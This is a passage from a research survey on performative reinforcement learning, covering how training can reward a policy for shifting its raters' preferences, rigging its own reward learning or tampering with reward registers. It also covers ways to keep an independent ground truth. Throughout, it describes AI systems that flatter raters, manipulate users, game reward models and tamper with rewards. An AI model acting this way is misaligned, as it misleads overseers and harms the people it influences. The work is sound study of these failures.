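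Mandal and colleagues also tested convergence in a gridworld, where a learner steers a shared character towards a goal and other agents can override its moves. The other agents respond to the learner's latest policy, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how abruptly they respond. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining failed to converge when $\beta$ was 200. With $\beta = 10$, it converged only if the penalty was large enough. Retraining may therefore cycle without reaching a stable policy in a testbed whose rater reacts sharply, for example by rejecting everything once it detects a trick.

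*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the response to the policy be gentle. Sensitivity bounds are hard to verify, and without them there may be no single fixed policy that is stable. The paper therefore considers mixtures, in which the learner draws one of several policies at random for each episode. A standard online learning method produces a mixture that is close to stable, and the remaining gap depends on how much the transition probabilities respond to the policy. The result doesn't assume that the reward responds smoothly. If only the reward source responds, the gap shrinks to zero as training continues, so training can approach a stable mixture even when a rater's scores change abruptly with the policy. This kind of stability gives a policy no credit for its influence, because it evaluates alternative policies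 in the environments the mixture produced, not in those they would produce themselves.

None of these theorems guarantees that a stable policy is good. *Performative Prediction* shows that stable and optimal points are close under certain conditions on the loss, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs prediction problems in which the only stable point is the worst available, by an arbitrarily large margin. Both results also measure performance by the training loss. In a testbed with a proxy reward, a stable policy can have an excellent score and very low true quality. If the 1.5 in the flattery example were 1.8, the ratio would still be below 1 and retraining would still converge, but to $a = 1$ and a quality of zero. Strong feedback can therefore do as much damage as credit for influence.

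Experimenters can weaken the feedback by taking some ratings from people who have never seen the policy's work. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that when only part of the data responds to the model, the ratio shrinks in proportion. If unexposed raters supplied two fifths of the ratings in the original flattery example, the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 and flattery would settle at 0.18 instead of 0.4, with a quality of about 0.97. This would prevent most of the drift, but manipulation would still be rewarded, and with full credit for influence the best policy would still choose $a = 1$.

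### How speed and horizon create credit

How quickly the reward source responds to the policy often determines whether an ordinary training algorithm gives credit for influence. Suppose a rater's opinion shifts during a conversation and the algorithm maximises the total rating for that conversation. Flattery in the opening turn then raises later ratings within the same total, and standard reinforcement learning will reinforce it. If the rater changes only between updates or between rounds of data collection, each update treats the current scores as fixed, and influence gets no credit unless something else in the training process connects one update with the next.

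Real users rarely change all at once. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) makes each new environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. Its algorithm deploys a policy several times before retraining and combines the data from those deployments. A slow response can make a short experiment misleading. If the flattery rater's expectation moved only a tenth of the way towards the current level in each round, flattery would still end at 0.4, but it would be only 0.16 in the tenth round, compared with 0.38 for a rater who adjusts fully each time.

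The planning horizon matters too. Suppose training maximises the discounted sum of all future scores, and the rater fully adjusts after each round. In the long run, flattery settles at

$$a = \frac{0.2}{0.5 - 1.5\gamma}$$

until this reaches 1. A discount factor of zero gives 0.4, the same as retraining without credit. A factor of 0.1 gives 0.57, with a quality of 0.67. At 0.2, flattery reaches its maximum, so a policy that gives the next round only a fifth of the weight of the present one already destroys all the quality. With the slow rater the threshold rises to about 0.71, because more of the benefit arrives later. This is still well below the 0.9 that Mandal and colleagues used in their gridworld.

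An algorithm can also give credit for influence explicitly. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the direction in which a policy should change to increase its performative value. When only the reward responds, the formula is

$$\nabla V(\pi,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big( A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla r_\pi(s_t,a_t) \Big)\right].$$

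Here $A$ is the advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's average, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The term with $A$ is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes high-scoring actions more likely. The term with $\nabla r_\pi$ is the credit for influence, which moves the policy towards behaviour that makes the reward source give higher rewards. At the stable point of the flattery example, the ordinary term is zero and the influence term is $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so an algorithm that includes the influence term keeps increasing flattery.

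Basu and colleagues ran their algorithm 20 times in a gridworld, for 1,000 iterations each. It reached an average return of about 18, while repeated retraining stayed near 0 and hardly changed its policy. They had no separate true reward, so they counted a higher return as success. They note that the gridworld is the only benchmark for performative reinforcement learning and call for better ones.

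Their formula needs an estimate of how the reward source responds, but Chen and Huang's algorithm does not. It tries slightly different policies, measures the reward each one earns in the environment it induces, and moves towards the better ones. Under assumptions that include a smooth response and a strong enough penalty, this reaches a performatively optimal policy. Comparing policies after the environment has responded to each of them is therefore enough to give credit for influence. Developers do something similar whenever they deploy several versions of a model and keep the one with the best ratings.

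### How credit enters by accident

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that were supposed to ignore their influence on later data. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behaviour is hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple tests, in which they expected a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

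One of these tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it now earns ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If it defected last time, it earns −½ for defecting and −1 for cooperating. Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. Because the reward for each move depends on the agent's previous move, this is a very small example of a reward source that responds to the policy. Always defecting is performatively stable and earns −½ per move, while always cooperating is performatively optimal and earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it shows that the agent has learned to give up immediate reward for future reward.

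Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, passed the test and learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward function hadn't changed and each agent's own learning algorithm still ignored the future. Similarly, in a prediction task, ordinary learners made accurate forecasts, but under population-based training they learned to make a worse forecast now to make later targets easier to predict.

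Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step and looked only at the latest reward, so the outer loop's longer horizon doesn't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploited a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher, and the outer loop copies it. They tested the two mechanisms separately. With an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. With no outer loop and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, but only from a specially chosen starting point. From other starting points, the agents always defected. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that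 a policy gets no credit for influence.

The same thing can happen in the flattery example if a developer chooses between two training runs. Suppose one policy has settled at $a = 0.4$ and another at 0.6, each with its own group of raters. The more flattering policy scores 1.30 against 1.16 because its raters have become more used to flattery, so the developer keeps it. If both policies had shared raters with an exposure of 0.5, the less flattering one would have scored higher, at 1.22 against 1.21. Choosing by ratings from separate groups rewards a policy for influencing its raters, even if neither training run did.

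Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy along these lines, called context swapping. It moves each learner through different copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any investment it makes. In most of their tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with ten learners and an outer loop that acted at every step, agents still cooperated up to about 20% of the time.

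It worked much less well in a simulated news service, where a recommender predicts which articles people will click. Showing people an article increases their interest in similar ones, and people return more often if they like what they see. Users change under any recommender in this simulation, but population-based training sped up the change. Predictions became accurate sooner, both the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, while less accurate ones caused less change than ordinary training.

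Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this extra shift, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. Groups of human raters could diverge in the same way. An experimenter who rotates policies among groups to avoid rewarding them for their own influence would need to keep the groups similar, or the policies would face a different task each time they moved.

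## Keeping a ground truth that the policy cannot move

In the flattery example, true quality was defined as $1-a^2$, regardless of what the rater came to like. An experimenter who works with a responsive rater has to find a quantity that can serve as the true reward in the same way. The rater's own judgement is the obvious evidence about quality, but the policy may have changed it by the end of the run. A rater who has come to enjoy flattery will sincerely say that the flattering answers are better. So the experimenter has to decide whose judgement counts as the true reward, and at what time.

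### A person with two reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. The standard model of a reinforcement learning task, called a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has a family of them:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

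$S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The new element is $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about the person that affects how they evaluate an action, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's reward function in cognitive state $\theta$ is $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

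Each reward function can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

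In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone, while influenced Bob assigns 100 and −100. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants it always to show them, so no policy is best for both.

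One way to settle the matter is to let Bob score each step as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}).$$

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Over $H$ steps, showing him the theories every time earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, and doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him the theories earns more over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows with each further step. If the horizon is unlimited and later rewards are discounted, showing him the theories earns more whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.55. Recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks optimise much the same sum, because users click according to the preferences they have at the time.

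Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic tasks with two cognitive states and no way back to the original one. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the loss from making the change occurs once while the benefit recurs at every later step.

More fundamentally, real-time reward is a poor ground truth for a testbed because it is the proxy reward itself. A policy that does well in training will do equally well in the final evaluation, whatever it has done to the rater. Asking Bob to score the whole episode at the end is even worse, because influence is then optimal even in an episode of one step. Influenced Bob gives the theories 100 in retrospect, whereas natural Bob would have given inaction only 10.

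Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob ends up with more total satisfaction requires two contested assumptions, that satisfaction adds up over time and that a point means the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob. Letting natural Bob strengthen his objection until it outweighs any amount of later enjoyment doesn't help, because influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

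Scoring every step by Bob's initial reward function makes the best policy depend on his state when the system first learns his preferences. If he starts in his natural state, the best policy sensibly leaves him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the theories. If he then drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system will influence him again, against his wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in the influenced state, he will express the same preference again.

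Maximising initial reward doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet, which gives him a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that an experimenter could avoid the choice by finding the one true reward function beneath Bob's changing ones, if one exists at all. Finding it would require either a correct model of every bias in human feedback or feedback from a person in ideal conditions, fully informed and perfectly calm.

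The mathematics can't settle the choice either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to inaction. When energised, she assigns 100 to nudges and −100 to inaction. Her case has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, but many people who would object to making Bob a conspiracy theorist would approve of nudging Diana. If those intuitions are right, no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can get both cases right, and the experimenter has to make a judgement about the case itself. Unlike developers, a testbed's designer can at least pick a task where hardly anyone disputes the answer.

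### Learning an answer and choosing one

A policy can also affect its own reward without changing anyone's preferences, by choosing where its evidence comes from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

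In the general version, an agent acts in an unknown environment $\mu$, and a prior $\xi$ gives the probability of each possible environment. The agent's actions and observations make up a history. After a complete history $h_n$ of $n$ steps, a learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

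The history appears twice inside the second sum. It determines both how well the agent performed and the standard used to judge that performance, so a policy can raise $V$ by performing better or by obtaining an easier standard.

Whether the child can do the latter depends on what the parents would say. Suppose they always agree, and are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. The answer is then a fact about the family, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

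$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent's history enters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Now suppose the parents make up their minds independently, so that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions after history $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable, which means that from any partial history $h_m$ the expected reward function

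$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process has this property, but this process is not uninfluenceable. Take the family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so $\eta$ would have to assign banking to every family where she gives that answer, including this one. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so $\eta$ would have to assign medicine to the same family. No rule can do both, and the child isn't discovering any fact that was there before the question.

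If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The expected reward function then depends on the policy, which makes the process riggable.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. One reward function rewards a white win and the other a black win, and the agent normally gets the one that matches its colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours. The chance of ending up with a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. After the swap, however, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning, so it makes the swap. An experimenter who checked only whether the policy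 had shifted the average learned reward would find nothing wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, as long as one may enlarge the set of possible environments. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Because the expected rewards are equal, optimal behaviour is unchanged, and the chess agent would still choose to lose. The constructed reward functions can also be odd. For the parents who decide independently, the construction assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the family where both say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor reward functions. Families where the parents disagree get an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. These average out correctly after each answer, but the first penalises success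 in medicine, which neither parent asked for.

A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. The optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

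Sometimes no relabelling is necessary. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career follows. Asking her is then worse under both reward functions, but the child still does it because $10 - 1$ is more than the 1 available to a doctor. This loss is useful evidence in a testbed because it is a loss whichever reward function the experimenter takes to be true.

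### A truth from a policy that never ran

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. An agent told to maximise the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that function. If the instruction refers instead to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function and put it inside. To prevent this influence, the instruction can refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a message inside, but the message reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

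The formal version replaces "if nobody had turned the agent on" with a default policy $\pi_0$, fixed in advance:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

For each environment, one works out which histories the default policy would produce and what the original process would have learned from them. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, neither of which the agent's actions can change.

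Armstrong and colleagues propose the counterfactual reward as a function for an agent to maximise, but in a testbed it can also serve as the true reward. The experimenter trains the policy on the riggable process and scores it with the counterfactual reward, as Armstrong and colleagues do in their own small experiment.

The experiment puts the career example on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is directly north of the agent and a stethoscope directly south. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The agent's reward function starts as an equal mixture of the two. When the agent first enters a parent's square, it receives that parent's answer and adopts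 the matching reward function. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

The agent can be in 12 positions and can believe in banking, in medicine, or equally in both, which makes 36 states. It uses Q-learning, with an exploration rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th update of each value. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. Their default policy takes three steps east, which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the correct reward function is by definition the one the mother would name. A standard agent trains on the riggable or influenceable process, and a counterfactual agent trains on the correct reward function.

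| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
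| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", asking her is pointless, and the counterfactual agent skips the trip. The standard agent spends five turns on it because its reward function changes only once it has heard her. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. The money is then worth nothing under the true reward function, but until the agent asks, it can count the money at half value, for a nominal reward of $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Any answer would leave it with the smaller reward of a doctor.

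When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. In half of all families the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. In the other half it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3. Its overall average is therefore 2.45, lower than the 4.9 an agent would have averaged by taking the money without asking either parent. The standard agent's nominal reward equals its true reward without any waste only when the parents always agree and the process is uninfluenceable.

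The parents' answers never change in this gridworld. The reward source responds to the policy only because the agent can choose whom to ask.

The measured damage also depends on the default policy. If the default had been to walk west to the father, his answer would have been correct. With no change in behavior, the agent that followed him would then have earned a true reward of 5.2 instead of 2.45, and the agent that consulted the mother and took the money would have earned −0.5 instead of 9.5. The experimenters had to stipulate that the mother was right because nothing in the grid makes her so.

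### What each candidate truth costs

The safest truth is a fact that the experimenter can check without asking for anyone's opinion, such as whether an answer in Countdown-Code solves the original problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a gridworld whose true reward is of this kind. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. The agent observes the reward

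$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal}),$$

and the two parameters sit on squares of the grid. At first they wrongly reward rocks. A visit to the user corrects them, but the agent can also switch a parameter between −1 and +1 by standing on its square. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. The experimenter can still score it with the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which the agent has no way to reach.

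That separation takes more care in a realistic simulation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform that drops the usual assumption that the agent's feedback is secure. As *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains, a function computes each reward and writes it to a register made of two physical blocks, whose distance apart encodes the value. The agent can corrupt the next reward by pushing one block, or every reward from then on by pushing the other. An experimenter must therefore record the true reward before the function writes it to the blocks, because any value read from them may be corrupted.

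Factual accuracy is only part of what people want from an answer. A policy could teach raters to prefer curt, overconfident explanations while keeping every statement correct, and a true reward based only on facts would not drop. Such a reward works best when the policy's influence leads raters to make definite mistakes, such as approving a wrong diagnosis.

For everything else, the experimenter needs somebody's judgement. The policy can't have affected the rater's judgement from before training, but the outputs to be judged won't exist until training is over. If the rater is a program, such as a language model, the experimenter can save a copy at the start and use it to score the final outputs. A person can't be copied, so the experimenter must either ask people in advance about the kinds of output the policy might produce, or fit a model to their early judgements and hope that it stays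 accurate on outputs unlike any they have seen.

Judgements collected before a run are partly a product of the questionnaire. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. They favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate, and their answers vary with whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Asking the same questions in the same order before every run would at least make the questionnaire's effect similar across runs.

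The more serious drawback of initial judgement, as Bob's case shows, is that it counts every later change of mind as an error. If a policy corrects a rater's misconception and the rater then prefers better answers, initial judgement may count the improvement as harm.

Judgement under a default policy allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* to evaluate recommenders for simulated users whose preferences were known exactly. The users' preferences shifted towards whatever they expected to find more engaging. Their choices were more predictable in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there. One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and a myopic one optimised only for the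 next step.

The long-term recommender scored higher, 7.49 against 5.71, when the researchers used the users' preferences at the time. It scored lower, −0.08 against 1.99, when they used the users' initial preferences. It also scored lower, −1.09 against 2.01, when they used the preferences that users would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. Since the long-term recommender did worse by both of these alternative standards, the verdict against it doesn't depend on which of the two one accepts. The size of the gap is weak evidence about real platforms, because the researchers set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

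Another long-term recommender, trained on the sum of all three scores, achieved 5.28 by current preferences, 6.21 by initial preferences and 4.57 by preferences under the random recommender. This shows that giving up a little engagement can greatly improve results on the other two measures. But because those measures are now part of the training objective, they are no longer an independent ground truth for this recommender, and a testbed would need a different one to judge it.

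Outside a simulation, nobody can observe the preferences that users would have had. The 2022 study therefore repeated the evaluation with a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded sessions of ten steps each. For the long-term recommender trained only on engagement, the estimated values were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by preferences under the random recommender, but both exact values were negative. The estimates still ranked this recommender below the one trained on all three scores. An estimated ground truth may be good enough to compare two policies even if it can't show whether either has done net harm.

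*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* states that estimating such a counterfactual requires the process by which people form their judgements to be learnable and to work the same way under the default policy as under the trained one. An agent could instead infer the intended reward directly from what the user says, but the designer would then have to specify how likely each statement is under each possible reward function. The usual assumption of a roughly rational user fails for statements that the agent has manipulated. A counterfactual truth can also miss legitimate corrections, because it leaves out changes a user makes to the reward function after seeing something that would never have happened under the default policy.

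With human raters, the simplest way to approximate judgement under a default policy is to recruit a panel of people who have never seen the policy's outputs. The panel can rate the final outputs, which no initial judgement could cover. This is expensive because rating exposes people to the outputs, so each person can serve only briefly before the experimenter must replace them. If the policy is already in wide use, there may be nobody left to recruit. Strangers are also poor judges of whether advice suited the person who asked for it.

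An unexposed panel can reveal that a policy has changed its raters, but it offers little protection against a policy that deceives everyone equally. For example, the policy that Liu and colleagues trained deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training. The panel's ratings must also stay out of training, so the unexposed people whose ratings can weaken the feedback between policy and raters, as described in the previous section, can't also provide the ground truth.

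The flattery example shows how much these truths can differ. Suppose other sources would have led people to expect a flattery level of 0.2 by the end of the experiment, even if the policy had never run. A panel recruited at that point would also expect this level. The judgement under the default policy is then the rater's formula with $a' = 0.2$, which gives $1 - a^2 + 0.5a$.

| Run | Flattery | Rater's score at the time | True quality | Initial judgement | Default policy, or late panel |
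|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rater | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Responsive rater, no credit for influence | 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Responsive rater, full credit | 1.0 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Every candidate truth shows the collapse under full credit, but they differ on the slower drift to 0.4, where quality falls by 0.15. The initial judgement falls by 0.09, because raters liked a little flattery from the start. The default judgement doesn't fall, because people who have got used to some flattery elsewhere don't mind more of it from the policy.

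One response to such disagreement is to require unanimity. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. This standard is often too cautious for deciding what an AI system should do, and in Bob's case only inaction meets it. It works better for reporting results. An experimenter can claim damage outright if there is a loss under every candidate true reward, and otherwise state which true reward the claim depends on.

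The experimenter also has to settle the definition of the true reward before training starts. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if humans can modify it while it runs, and that avoiding this requires people to work out a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" requires defining what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Developers have good reason to correct a reward source during training, so a realistic testbed will usually include a riggable one. The true reward can stay outside that process, but if the experimenter amends it after seeing what the policy did, it also depends on the policy. If the original definition turns out to be faulty, the experimenter can limit the harm by rescoring every run, including the one with the frozen rater, under the corrected definition and publishing both sets of scores.

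## Reward models refitted on the policy's own outputs

The easiest responsive reward source to build is a reward model that the experimenter keeps refitting on the policy's recent outputs, using labels from a fixed labeller. If the labeller is a program, such as a gold reward model or a game's scoring rule, it can also serve as the true reward. No policy can change how the program scores outputs, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose which of a rater's earlier, later or hypothetical opinions to treat as the true reward.

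### The loop

With a language model, each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. The gold model marks the response it scores higher as the preferred one.
3. The experimenter trains a reward model on these comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the new reward model.

The optimised policy then writes the responses for the next round. At intervals during step 4, the experimenter scores the policy with the gold model to see whether the true reward is rising with the proxy. The original gold-model design is a single round of this loop.

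From the second round on, the experimenter has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. The new reward model can learn from the newest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of them that keeps the dataset at a constant size. The policy can train on the newest reward model's scores, on the average or the lowest of all the reward models' scores, or on the scores of a single model made by averaging their weights. The policy can restart each round from the original fine-tuned model, continue from the last checkpoint, or start somewhere between the two.

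### Online and frozen reward models in Atari

Reward models were refitted on a policy's own outputs before the method was used on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. The agent played, a labeller compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons, all at the same time. In many runs, the labeller was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The simulator computed that reward by a simple rule, which makes it a more secure standard than a gold model's score.

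"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested a version that collected all its labels at the start of training instead of throughout. It used the same number of labels as the full method, 700 on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari, but performed poorly. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

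Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 preference comparisons, 500 of them collected at the start and the rest during training. They then froze the fully trained reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with a changing reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

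The frozen model had learned from every label the successful run used, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference. Those labels covered the first agent's path through the game, but the second agent took another path and found loopholes that nobody had labelled. When the reward model is refitted during training, an agent that starts to exploit a loophole produces clips of itself doing so, the labeller marks them down, and the next refit closes the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Performance sometimes dropped during online training too, especially when labels were noisy, but only temporarily.

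Both teams had to keep the learner from getting information about the true reward from the environment. Ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed such endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead. Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the score on the screen, because the reward model could have used it in place of the labels.

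### What further rounds should add

The Atari results show that refitting helps, but not how much improvement to expect from each round. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict this. The formula uses the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the trained policy's responses, so it measures how much more likely training has made those responses.

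A single round that covers the distance $d$ brings a gold reward of $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Now divide the same distance into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same formula, the total is

$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

Refitting therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. The benefit is larger if the policy moves further from its starting point or if the reward model is easier to exploit, since $\beta$ measures how quickly optimisation against it stops raising the gold reward. The term with $\alpha$ doesn't change, so refitting doesn't reduce the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, the kind caused by ordinary noise in the proxy.

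For example, if $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$ (a KL divergence of 100), one round gives a gold reward of 3.09, close to the maximum for a single round at any distance. Two rounds give 5.17 and four give 7.25. Each further round adds less than the one before, but the reward given by the formula never levels off.

The prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the original policy. The second is that each round starts where the last one stopped and the distances add up, so four rounds of length 2.5 leave the policy at a distance of 10. The total would be smaller if a later round partly reversed an earlier one.

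Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. With the same numbers, ten rounds give a gold reward of 10, the amount the policy would earn with no over-optimisation ($\beta = 0$). A hundred rounds give 16.9, which makes no sense because it exceeds that amount. The formula's slope is infinite at a distance of zero, so it exaggerates the benefit of very short rounds.

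### Four rounds against a gold model

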